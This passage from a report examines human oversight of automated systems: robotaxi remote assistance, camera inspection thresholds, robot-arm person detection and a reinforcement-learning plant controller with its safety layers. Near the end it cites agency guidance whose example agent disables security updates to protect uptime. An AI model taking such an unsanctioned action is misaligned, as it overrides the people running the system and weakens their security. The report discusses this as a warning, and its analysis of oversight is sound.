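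All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, which is a more serious problem than where the staff work. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate how often agents make mistakes or judge whether a company employs enough of them. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that requests per mile had fallen. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

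Tesla told Markey that it allows teleoperation as a last resort, so that it can move a stranded robotaxi without sending someone to it. A remote operator may take control only when the car's speed is 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph.

By July 2026 Tesla had reported three crashes with a remote operator in control, according to Electrek (2026). In July 2025 an operator took over a car that would not move forward and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In both cases, a Tesla employee in the car had asked for help. The third crash was in Houston. The speed limit made these crashes less severe but did not prevent them. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate, because the company does not disclose how often its operators drive. A rate would also make the operators look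 worse than ordinary drivers, because they take over only where the software has already failed.

### When every car asks at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but at some junctions they sent an agent a request for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over.

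A simple calculation shows how a team that is large enough on a normal day can fall so far behind. (Waymo does not publish its real figures, so these are illustrative.) Suppose that each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, and that each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds. The number of agents needed is

3,000 × 30 s ÷ 3,600 s = 25.

If 1,000 cars then request help at the same moment, those 25 agents need 1,000 × 30 ÷ 25 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, to answer them all. The average car waits about ten minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

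Even this assumes that no other requests arrive. If the usual requests continue, they keep all 25 agents busy, and the backlog never clears. On a larger team, only the agents not handling the usual requests can work on the backlog.

| Agents on duty | Time to clear 1,000 extra requests if no others arrive | Time if the usual requests continue |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 minutes | Never clears |
| 50 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
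| 70 | 7 minutes | 11 minutes |

Planning for the average number of requests for help works if cars run into trouble independently, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same trouble at once. Delays can also cause more delays. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so a company may need to release particular cars first instead of answering requests in order of arrival. He also questions whether a car that stops in a traffic lane until a person replies should count as SAE Level 4, which requires a car to reach safety by itself.

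Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is not entirely clear, because the software generated the requests. To fix the problem, Waymo changed the software, which now gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

As fleets grow, the only affordable option is probably for cars to request help less often. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars. At the rates assumed above, they would keep 167 agents busy on an ordinary day, and a citywide emergency would require many more. But each request that Waymo eliminates removes a chance for a person to catch an error, so the company needs evidence that the cars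 decide well enough alone.

### The case for less human control

The best evidence for relying on the cars is their crash record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, published the study in July 2026.

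The main difficulty was counting the same kind of crash for Waymo and for human drivers. Companies must report even trivial contacts involving automated vehicles to the federal government, while state databases contain only crashes reported to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of crashes across all the highly automated vehicles in the federal data. They then calculated crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers, using federal mileage estimates for the human drivers.

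The result depends on those judgements, on descriptions the companies wrote, and on mileage Waymo supplied. People do not report every crash they should, which makes human drivers look safer and probably biases the comparison against Waymo. Other biases could favour Waymo, since robotaxis may drive on different roads or at different times from other cars in the same city. The 68% gap is large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. However, the finding applies only to the cars studied, and reading every description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

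Waymo's own figures are even more favourable. It told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It is too early to compare deaths alone, because American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

Waymo's cars can brake in an emergency better than any remote helper could, as a collision in Santa Monica, California, shows. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between stopped vehicles, in front of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. Waymo says that the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that by its own model an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. She had minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi helped after the collision by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb, according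 to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The crash figures are therefore a good argument against putting a driver back in the seat, but a weaker one for removing the remote agents, because the cars in the study could call on agents and nobody has measured how they would do without them.

The crash figures also leave out most of what went wrong in Austin. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault that led to the recall, and the car that acted on the wrong "No" hit nobody, so neither would have raised its crash rate. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children. Its record can also go out of date quickly, because the August 2025 release changed how cars behaved around school buses within weeks of reaching the fleet.

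## Factory vision: when to send a doubtful image to a person

A Waymo car requests help when its software meets an ambiguous scene. Factories that inspect products by camera can divide the work in much the same way, with the model deciding the clear cases and an inspector looking at the doubtful ones. Unlike a car stopped at a junction, a sheet of steel can wait for an answer without blocking traffic, so the inspector's time matters mainly because it costs money. The hard part is deciding which images count as doubtful.

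### Two networks and a stack of steel photographs

Wiggerthale and Reich (2025), of Furtwangen University in Germany, built such a system in *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (*Processes*). R4VR is their procedure for building human checks into each stage of a model's life cycle. They used photographs of steel surfaces from a 2019 competition, 12,568 of them labelled. Each photograph shows either defect-free steel or one of four defects: pitting, crazing, scratches or patches.

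Two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, were each trained at first on a different random half of the training images, to reduce the chance that they would make the same mistakes.

The finished system sends an image to a person if the two networks give it different labels or if either network is too uncertain. To measure uncertainty, the researchers had a network label the same image many times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and calculated how much the answers varied. The system also flags any image that is too bright or too dark for the label it received.

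Wiggerthale and Reich added the brightness check after studying failures. The first versions of the two networks were right about 85% and 88% of the time. Disagreement and uncertainty checks together flagged 1,665 test images, between a fifth and a quarter of the total. About 34% of the flagged images had unusual exposure, compared with 2.4% of the others. Wiggerthale and Reich retrained both networks with artificially altered copies of the photographs, which raised their accuracy to about 97% and 98%, and then set the brightness limits. They also looked at heat maps of the pixels that had most influenced each label and found 67 unflagged images in which those pixels were not on the defect.

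### What "under 0.1%" counts

In the final test, six images had a wrong label and triggered no warning. Four showed sound steel and two showed defects. The test set contained somewhere between 6,600 and 8,000 images, so these six were less than 0.1% of the total, which is the study's headline result.

The system's combined accuracy was about 96%, so roughly 260 to 320 images had wrong labels, and the warnings covered about 98% of those. The 98% figure means little without the number of images that people had to review, because a system that flagged every image would have no undetected errors. Wiggerthale and Reich do not report that number for the final version. Its better networks probably triggered fewer warnings than the first ones, but the brightness limits would have added some.

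The figure also depends on an inspector correcting every flagged error, but no inspector took part in the test. If an inspector corrected 80% of 260 flagged errors, 52 would remain. With the six unflagged errors, the total would be 58 out of 6,600 images, or 0.9%, and most of those would be errors the inspector had been warned about.

The test was probably easier than a real production line, because the researchers had studied the flagged test images before retraining and then used the same images for the final test. They told the journal's reviewers that they had no industrial partner to let them try the system in production. An earlier version of the paper, *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems* (2025), used only 1,800 images and claimed that the system identified every wrong prediction. The researchers dropped that claim when they moved to the larger dataset.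 Small tests easily produce perfect scores. The earlier version's validation stage used 144 images, and finding no undetected error in that many is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

### Choosing a threshold

A simpler system has one model and sends a person every image whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Suppose a factory takes *N* images a day, the model decides a fraction *a* of them, a fraction *r* of those decisions are wrong, and each review takes *s* seconds. Then *N* × *a* × *r* errors go undetected each day, and the reviews take *N* × (1 − *a*) × *s* seconds. Engineers can measure *a* and *r* for any threshold on labelled images kept out of training.

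The figures below are illustrative, for 10,000 images a day and 30 seconds per review.

| Confidence threshold | Decided automatically | Error rate among those | Undetected errors | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4% | 400 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 92% | 1.5% | 138 | 6.7 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 0.4% | 34 | 12.5 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 25 |

Each increase in the threshold requires more reviews per error caught than the one before. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 sends 700 more images to a person, and about one in seven has a wrong label. Raising it again to 0.99 sends another 1,500 images, of which only one in 56 has a wrong label.

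### Confident answers to unfamiliar images

These error rates hold only while the factory's images resemble those the engineers used to measure them. A typical classifier's scores for its labels must add up to 1, so the steel model can give a new kind of defect one of its five labels with high confidence.

Wiggerthale and Reich showed ResNet18 only the most influential pixels of each image and gradually added the rest. The uncertainty score was about 0.05 with 5% of the pixels, rose to 0.28 with a quarter of them, and fell back to about 0.05 with the whole image. They think a reliable model should behave like this, because a network given so few pixels is certain that it cannot identify the image. But the network has no label for "cannot identify". Low uncertainty means only that it keeps giving similar answers, so an uncertainty limit would pass a nearly blank image as readily as a clear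 one. Checks on the image itself, such as the brightness limits, protect better, but only against faults that somebody has thought to measure.

The system never flags confident errors, so reviewing more of the flagged images will not expose them. An inspector therefore has to audit a random sample of accepted parts as well, whatever the model's score. These audits are also the most direct way to notice drift. Wiggerthale and Reich recommend random checks, for instance once per shift, and acknowledge that their method does not otherwise address long-term drift.

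Sample size determines what an audit can find. If a share *q* of the accepted parts is defective, a random sample of *n* parts contains at least one defective part with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With 200 parts per shift and *q* at 0.1%, the probability is 18%. If a new supplier's steel pushes *q* up to 1%, the probability becomes 87%, so the first shift's sample would usually include a defective part. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would show only in totals over many shifts. This assumes that the auditor recognises the defects in the sample.

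### What a review is worth

A factory can choose its threshold by comparing costs. Let *p* be the chance that a part is defective, *c* the cost of a review, *d* the share of defects that the reviewer catches, and *L* the loss if a defective part gets through. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the factory pays *c* and still loses *L* if the reviewer misses a defect, which makes *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The review is cheaper when

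*p* > *c*/(*dL*).

If a review costs $0.50, the reviewer catches 80% of defects and a missed defect costs $500, a review is worth its cost when the chance of a defect is above 0.50/(0.8 × 500) = 0.125%. If the model gives a part a 99% chance of being sound, the 1% chance of a defect is eight times this threshold, so the part should go to a person.

The loss from a miss has the largest effect on the threshold. For a cosmetic scratch that costs $5, the threshold is 12.5%, and the model can decide nearly everything. For a $50,000 failure, it is one in 80,000. Nobody could realistically check whether a model's probabilities are accurate at that level, so the factory should review every part, ideally with a second kind of test. Even the one-in-800 threshold is hard to check, because an audit of 8,000 parts with that level of risk would contain only about ten defects.

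The rule leaves out the cost of sound parts that reviewers wrongly reject. If reviewers scrap a share *f* of sound parts, each worth *S*, the threshold becomes (*c* + *fS*)/(*dL* + *fS*). With *f* at 1% and *S* at $20, the threshold rises from 0.125% to about 0.175%.

### Why inspectors miss rare defects

The assumption that a reviewer catches 80% of defects is optimistic. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that people who visually inspect every machined part find 50–80% of the defective ones, and that reaching the upper end requires considerable training, which many manufacturers do not provide. Missed defects can also affect the model. Wiggerthale and Reich propose labelling every image "OK" unless the operator reports a defect, so a defect the operator overlooks would become a training example of sound steel.

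Inspectors do worse when defects are rare, even if each defect is just as visible. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the best-known experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and experience does not remove it. In the breast-screening study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%.

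In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how well a person can tell a defect from a sound surface, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the rarity of defects mainly changes the criterion. Inspectors can still see the defect but require stronger evidence to report it, and they may also stop searching sooner. This habit is sensible when the two kinds of error cost about the same, but not when a miss costs $500 and an unnecessary second look costs fifty cents.

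Telling people whether each answer was right can make matters worse, because they learn from a long run of confirmed "no defect" answers how rare defects are. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people's decision threshold shifted only when they received such feedback.

Most of the obvious remedies have failed. Making people wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and only one increased detection. That remedy, short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, also produced more false alarms.

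Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a version that a factory could copy. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among misshapen Ls in 250 images, a tenth of which contained one. The researchers then added 50 images and told participants after each one whether they had been right. For about half of the participants, the added images all contained a T and were scattered among the others. For the rest, they came in a block and only half contained a T. Participants found more of the real targets with both versions, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports similarly project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, though mainly to train and monitor staff.

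Under the cost rule, adding images of known defects could save more than it costs. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 images, ten of them with defects. Adding 100 images of known defects raises the share with defects from 1% to 10% and costs $50 in extra reviews. If the reviewer's miss rate fell from 30% to 16%, as it did in the Wolfe experiment when real targets became more common, the factory would avoid 1.4 misses on average, worth $700. The gain could be much smaller, because added images may not reduce misses as much as real defects do.

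Added images of defects also help mainly with defects that look similar. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the added images. Adding images of known scratches would therefore do little to help an inspector find a new kind of crack.

A second reviewer is another option, but the evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second person reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. At the costs above, if the two reviewers missed defects independently, a second review would be worth paying for only when *p* exceeded 0.50/(0.2 × 0.8 × 500) = 0.625%, five times the threshold for the first. In practice, two people often miss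 the same faint defect, so the second review is worth less.

Sending only doubtful images to people reduces the problem by itself. If 0.5% of parts are defective, and the model flags 5% of parts, including 90% of the defective ones, then 9% of the images a reviewer sees contain a defect. But only about one in 1,900 accepted parts is defective. People are worst at finding defects this rare, so a factory most needs to add known defects when auditors check accepted parts.

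### Detecting people near a robot arm

Some factory cameras watch for workers who come too close to a machine. These systems cannot send a doubtful image to a person for review, because the machine may hit somebody before the reviewer answers. Factories have traditionally protected workers with cages, light barriers that stop the machine when something crosses them, and slow robots. Learned models could let people and faster robots work in the same space, but the models have to detect people almost without fail.

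In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich describe an attempt to detect people near a robot arm with three ceiling cameras. The arm must stop for a person but keep working when a driverless transport vehicle passes, so the system has to tell the two apart. The safety level the researchers chose requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

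The model missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people in the test images, or 25%. The images were deliberately chosen to include difficult cases, so the model would probably miss a smaller share of people on an ordinary day. It failed when a box hid most of a worker's body, when someone crouched or bent down, and when clothing such as a fire-protection suit changed a person's outline.

The researchers calculate that combining nine consecutive frames would be enough, because the chance of missing the person in all nine is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁵. They point out that this works only if the misses are statistically independent. Misses are not independent when a worker is tying a shoe, because the worker is still bent over in the next frame. If one worker in 100 wears a suit that the model never recognises, the miss rate cannot fall below 1% however many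 frames the system combines.

The calculation also compares a probability per nine frames with a limit per hour. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 4,000 groups of nine. If a person stood near the arm for the whole hour, the system would miss them completely in an average of 0.016 groups, or about once every 60 hours. Most such misses would be harmless, because the arm would only hurt the person if it were moving towards them at that moment, but 60 hours is far short of 100,000.

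Two of the researchers' other measures are more promising. They used more than one camera, so a worker hidden from one by a box may be visible to another. They also added a conventional motion detector, which responds to movement regardless of appearance and so can detect moving people the model fails to recognize. However, it can miss a person who keeps still, such as a technician studying a part or someone who has collapsed. It also cannot by itself tell a worker from a transport vehicle, so if any movement could stop the arm, the factory would lose some of the flexibility the learned model was meant to provide.

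### Two deaths in Goseong

On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt, killing him. He worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check that this one was working properly. Early coverage, including The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers, which would be a misclassification.

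The police rejected this account within days. The head of investigations at the local station said that the robot was not an advanced, AI-powered machine and only moved boxes onto pallets, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). Its sensors were designed to identify boxes. Another officer said that security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. Early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, though police were still looking for defects, Kim reported for the Associated Press in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. None of this suggests that a learned model was at fault, so the death should not count as an example of one failing.

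A second death in the same county shows how a human check can fail. On 21 September 2026 a robot at a food factory stopped, and staff went in to deal with it. Police believe that one worker came out, thought his colleague had left too, and restarted the machine, according to the South Korean newspaper 서울신문 (2026) in *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져*. The colleague died four days later. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reports that he had stayed inside to tidy products on a pallet and that nobody noticed him before the restart. Neither report attributes the death to a learned model.

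A simple lock could have prevented that restart. If everyone who enters takes a key with them, and the machine cannot start until every key is back in place, nobody has to remember who is inside. A person detector could add another check before the machine starts, but a worker bending over a pallet, partly hidden by boxes, is the kind of person the Fraunhofer model tended to miss.

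## Process plants: learned models in the control room

The contents of a distillation column change far more slowly than a robot arm moves, so control room operators often have minutes to notice a model's mistake. But the mistake can be harder to see, because operators know the inside of the column only through its instruments. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned model supplied by Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has controlled two valves on such a column since 2022. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR during the first long test and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

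### Two valves, every 15 minutes

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by heating a mixture of substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, because swings can spoil the product. Some of the heat comes from steam, which is expensive, and some is waste heat. Operators tried to use as much waste heat as possible without disturbing the level, while the weather and the composition of the feed kept changing.

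Most of the plant already ran automatically. The standard method in such plants is PID control, which calculates a valve setting from the error *e*, the gap between the target and the measured value:

valve setting = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*ₔ d*e*/d*t*.

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, and engineers choose the constants. PID control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once. Advanced process control uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust the PID targets, but it could not balance level against waste heat on this column either. Operators therefore adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article sponsored by Yokogawa.

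### From a simulator to the real column

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. A simple reward for this column could be

*r* = −(*h* − *h*\*)² − *λs*,

where *h* is the liquid level, *h*\* the target, *s* the steam used, and *λ* the weight that engineers give to saving steam. (The formula is only an illustration.) If *λ* is too large, the program earns most by saving steam and letting the level wander. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward the key to the method.

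Trial and error on the real column could have ruined the product or caused an accident, so the engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the model there. Yokogawa (2022) describes the checks that followed. The engineers tested the model on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then on live data. They also asked experienced operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommended valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. The engineers went back to training if they found the model's behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear.

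The National Academies describe two weaknesses that make such checks necessary. Reinforcement learning can find controllers that are highly effective but unstable, and a model trained in a simulator may fail where the simulator differs from reality. Six months of live recommendations should reveal the common differences, but perhaps few of the rare ones.

The model set the valves itself only after that, and within fixed limits. Operators monitored the column through their usual control system, with its alarms still active, and could switch the model off. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits, but does not describe any explanation that operators saw on their screens.

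In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the first long run to ask whether they could stop the model, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. Nobody stopped it. The calls suggest that operators did not feel free to use the override on their own judgement, at least while the companies were trying to complete an unbroken run. A phone call is a short delay on a slow column, but a clear rule that operators may stop the model first and explain afterwards would be safer.

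### The companies' results

The model ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. At the old rate, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,400 times in that period. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over nearly a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, the model used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage saving for the whole plant is presumably much smaller. By 2026 the model had run for more than four years without any problems of its own, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

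These figures all come from the companies involved, which benefit from reporting success. The 2023 announcement presents the model as robust because the "same AI control model" stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but the later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both accounts may be true if they refer to different shutdowns, or if Yokogawa counts the new version as the same model. But if engineers had to revise the model because the plant had changed, the evidence of robustness is weaker.

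The results are still believable for ordinary operation, since a company is unlikely to keep a troublesome controller for four years. They say much less about rare failures. If a system runs for *T* hours without failing, the highest failure rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*T*. Four years is roughly 35,000 hours, so the limit is

3/35,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or one failure every 16 months. To show that failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours, the column would have to run without one for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years. Strictly, each new version of the model restarts the count, and the plant's staff were already working on another one.

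### The layers around the model

Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Plants had been built with layers of protection long before anyone used learned models, so that if one layer failed, another would be in place.

| Layer | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | Block valve settings outside a fixed range | A series of permitted settings adds up to a dangerous state |
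| Ordinary control system | Runs the process when the model is off | It can't do the model's job, so a person has to |
| Alarm and operator | Alert a person, who corrects the problem | The alarm uses the faulty sensor, or the operator is overloaded |
| Interlocks | Block actions that could start a hazard | Nobody anticipated the action |
| Safety instrumented system | Brings the plant to a safe state when fixed limits are crossed | It shares a sensor, valve or power supply with the controller |

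Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives figures for some of these layers. Designers may not claim that an ordinary control system fails less often than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. They typically assume that an operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may assume one time in 100. The guidance is far more cautious about relying on people than Uber was when it made the operator its main protection in emergencies.

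*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the regulator HSE, limits how much risk reduction a company may claim from a person answering an alarm. If the company claims that this arrangement cuts a risk by more than a factor of ten, the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and valve counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet the standard for one.

Suppose an ordinary controller lets a column overfill once in 11 years, the operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 11 × 10 × 100 = 11,000 years. If a learned controller failed every 16 months, the highest failure rate consistent with four trouble-free years, the interval would fall to about 1,300 years. A controller can therefore affect safety even if nobody relies on it as a safeguard,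 because each time it fails, the operator or the safety system must prevent an accident.

Sharing a sensor shortens the interval even more. If the controller fails because of a bad sensor that also feeds the alarm, the operator gets no warning, and the interval drops from 1,300 years to about 130. If the safety system also uses that sensor, the interval drops to 16 months. HSE therefore wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, for instance through physically separate sensors and wiring or a different technology.

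### A faulty sensor in two designs

According to Yokogawa, a model in plant control can set the valves itself, set targets for conventional controllers, or suggest targets to an operator. The operator's job differs most between the first and third uses. The example of a faulty level sensor shows how much protection the operator's approval adds.

Suppose the target level is 50%, an ordinary alarm sounds at 70%, and a separate switch shuts the column down at 85%. The level sensor starts to read too low, and its error grows by one percentage point an hour. A model that acts directly lets more liquid collect until the reading returns to 50%. After 20 hours the true level is 70%, but the alarm does not sound because it uses the same sensor. After 35 hours the separate switch shuts the column down, although the screen has shown about 50% throughout.

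A model that only advises would recommend the same valve settings, and an operator who saw the same reading would have little reason to refuse them. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, the operator would enter about 140 of them before the shutdown, and each would raise the true level by a quarter of a point. Requiring the operator's approval helps here only if the operator compares the reading with other evidence, such as the flows into and out of the column.

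With a sudden fault, approval is worth much more. If the reading drops from 50% to 20% within a minute, a model that acts directly may move the valves as far as its limits allow, and the operator has to diagnose the fault while the column fills. If the model only advises, nothing changes until the operator enters the new settings. An experienced operator would probably suspect the sensor, because so much liquid could hardly have left the column in a minute. (A simple rule that rejects impossible jumps in a reading would protect both designs.)

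A PID controller would also follow the drifting sensor, so this weakness is not specific to machine learning. But operators know how a PID controller normally responds, whereas the Yokkaichi model makes moves that surprise them, so an odd valve position is a weaker sign of a fault when the model is in control. A model that uses many sensors may depend less on any one of them, although its response to combinations of readings it wasn't trained on is hard to predict.

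Approval also becomes less useful with repetition. Four recommendations an hour come to about 35,000 a year, and operators are unlikely to examine them all carefully. ENEOS used approval only for the first six months, when operators had the most reason to be suspicious, which seems a sensible use of their attention.

CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries are more cautious in their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. They advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. ENEOS's arrangement does not fit that advice well, though it is easier to defend on a slow column with two valves and separate safety equipment than it would be on a process that can become dangerous in seconds.

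### Alarms that nobody has time for

A person on the loop depends on alarms. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) cites an industry guideline under which an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour. Johnsen and Park argue that an operator who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation should not be blamed for the outcome.

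Many control rooms already have trouble with alarms. Johnsen and Park list the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, among accidents in which operators faced many alarms and a high workload. When Norway's petroleum safety regulator audited alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, it criticized all but one installation.

Learned models that predict equipment failures can add to the load. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns, and they advise companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 500 machines once a day and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. It produces about five false alarms a day, or 1,825 a year. If ten machines fail that year and the model predicts nine of the failures, about one alarm in 200 is genuine. An operator who learns to ignore the alarms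 because nearly all of them are false will also miss the real failures the model predicts.

Most of HSE's remedies predate machine learning. Plants should rank alarms by urgency, group related ones, suppress those from out-of-service equipment, and log matters that need no operator action. A 30-day maintenance prediction can go on a list for the next morning's meeting, where someone has time to check it.

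### Keeping the fallback usable

Plant staff told Yokogawa that if anything went wrong, they could stop the model and return to normal operation. For these two valves, normal operation meant manual control, because no conventional controller had managed the job. The fallback therefore depends on operators keeping a skill they last used routinely in early 2022. Reverting to an earlier version of the model is a second fallback, but it protects only against a bad update, because if a sensor fails, the old version receives the same false reading.

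The people with that skill are also leaving. When ENEOS Materials adopted the model, Masataka Masutani, a manager there, described the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's severe challenges. The model relieves the shortage from day to day, but it also gives new recruits little chance to learn manual control. After some years, there may be nobody on a shift who can run the column without it.

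The agencies also warn of this loss of skill but do not estimate how fast it happens. One ENEOS employee says people can also learn new techniques by watching the model, and they may well learn better valve strategies that way. But Bainbridge argued that watching a process does not maintain the ability to control it. The same interview includes a remark that the model's reliability is "100%", which is a little worrying because someone who believes it has no reason to look for a drifting sensor.

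Regular practice would sacrifice little of the steam saving. Suppose that four crews work 12-hour shifts and each controls the column by hand for one shift a month. That is 48 hours out of about 720, so the plant would lose one-fifteenth of its saving, which would fall from 40% to about 37%. The risk of poor product would also rise somewhat during those shifts. The engineers have already built a simulator to train the model, and operators could use it to rehearse sensor faults that nobody would stage on a real column.

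### The agencies' advice on control and responsibility

The 2025 guidance makes people responsible for functional safety, which means protecting people and property from physical harm. The agencies write that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions by itself, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They advise companies to consider established technology before AI. ENEOS did this when it kept its working PID controllers and used AI for a job they could not do.

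To deal with drift, the agencies recommend recording the model's inputs and outputs, defining safe operating bounds, and testing the model again as conditions change. Companies should decide in advance how poor its performance may become before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also plan for the model's failure in their emergency procedures, including how to bypass the model, and obtain the right to disable AI features in equipment they buy. This advice is sensible but voluntary, and the agencies leave each company to set its own thresholds. A company that sets them after a problem has begun will be tempted to choose thresholds that keep the plant running.

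CISA (2026) announced further guidance on 1 May 2026, this time on AI agents. These are programs, usually built around a large language model, that plan and carry out tasks using other software without continuous human intervention. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them unrestricted access to critical systems. They also recommend that a person approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

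One of their examples is an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. A plant controller whose reward puts too much weight on saving steam has the same flaw. But the Yokkaichi model can move only two valves, so engineers can write down limits for everything it does. That would be much harder for an agent that can choose among many tools.

The agencies also want agents to stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain. This works only if the agent detects the uncertainty, and the agencies acknowledge that language models often give plausible answers to questions beyond their knowledge. Stopping is also harder in a chemical plant than in an office, because the process continues when the software halts and something else has to take control of the valves immediately. The 2026 guidance covers office and business computing, and refers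 industrial operators to the 2025 document.

### What a thin accident record can show

Neither set of guidance cites a plant accident caused by a learned model. The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional generator and invented business scenarios, although a real accident would have made their warnings more persuasive. The industrial disasters that Johnsen and Park discuss, such as Texas City, involved poor alarms and heavy workloads and happened years before the Yokkaichi trial. This is too little evidence to establish that no such accident has occurred.

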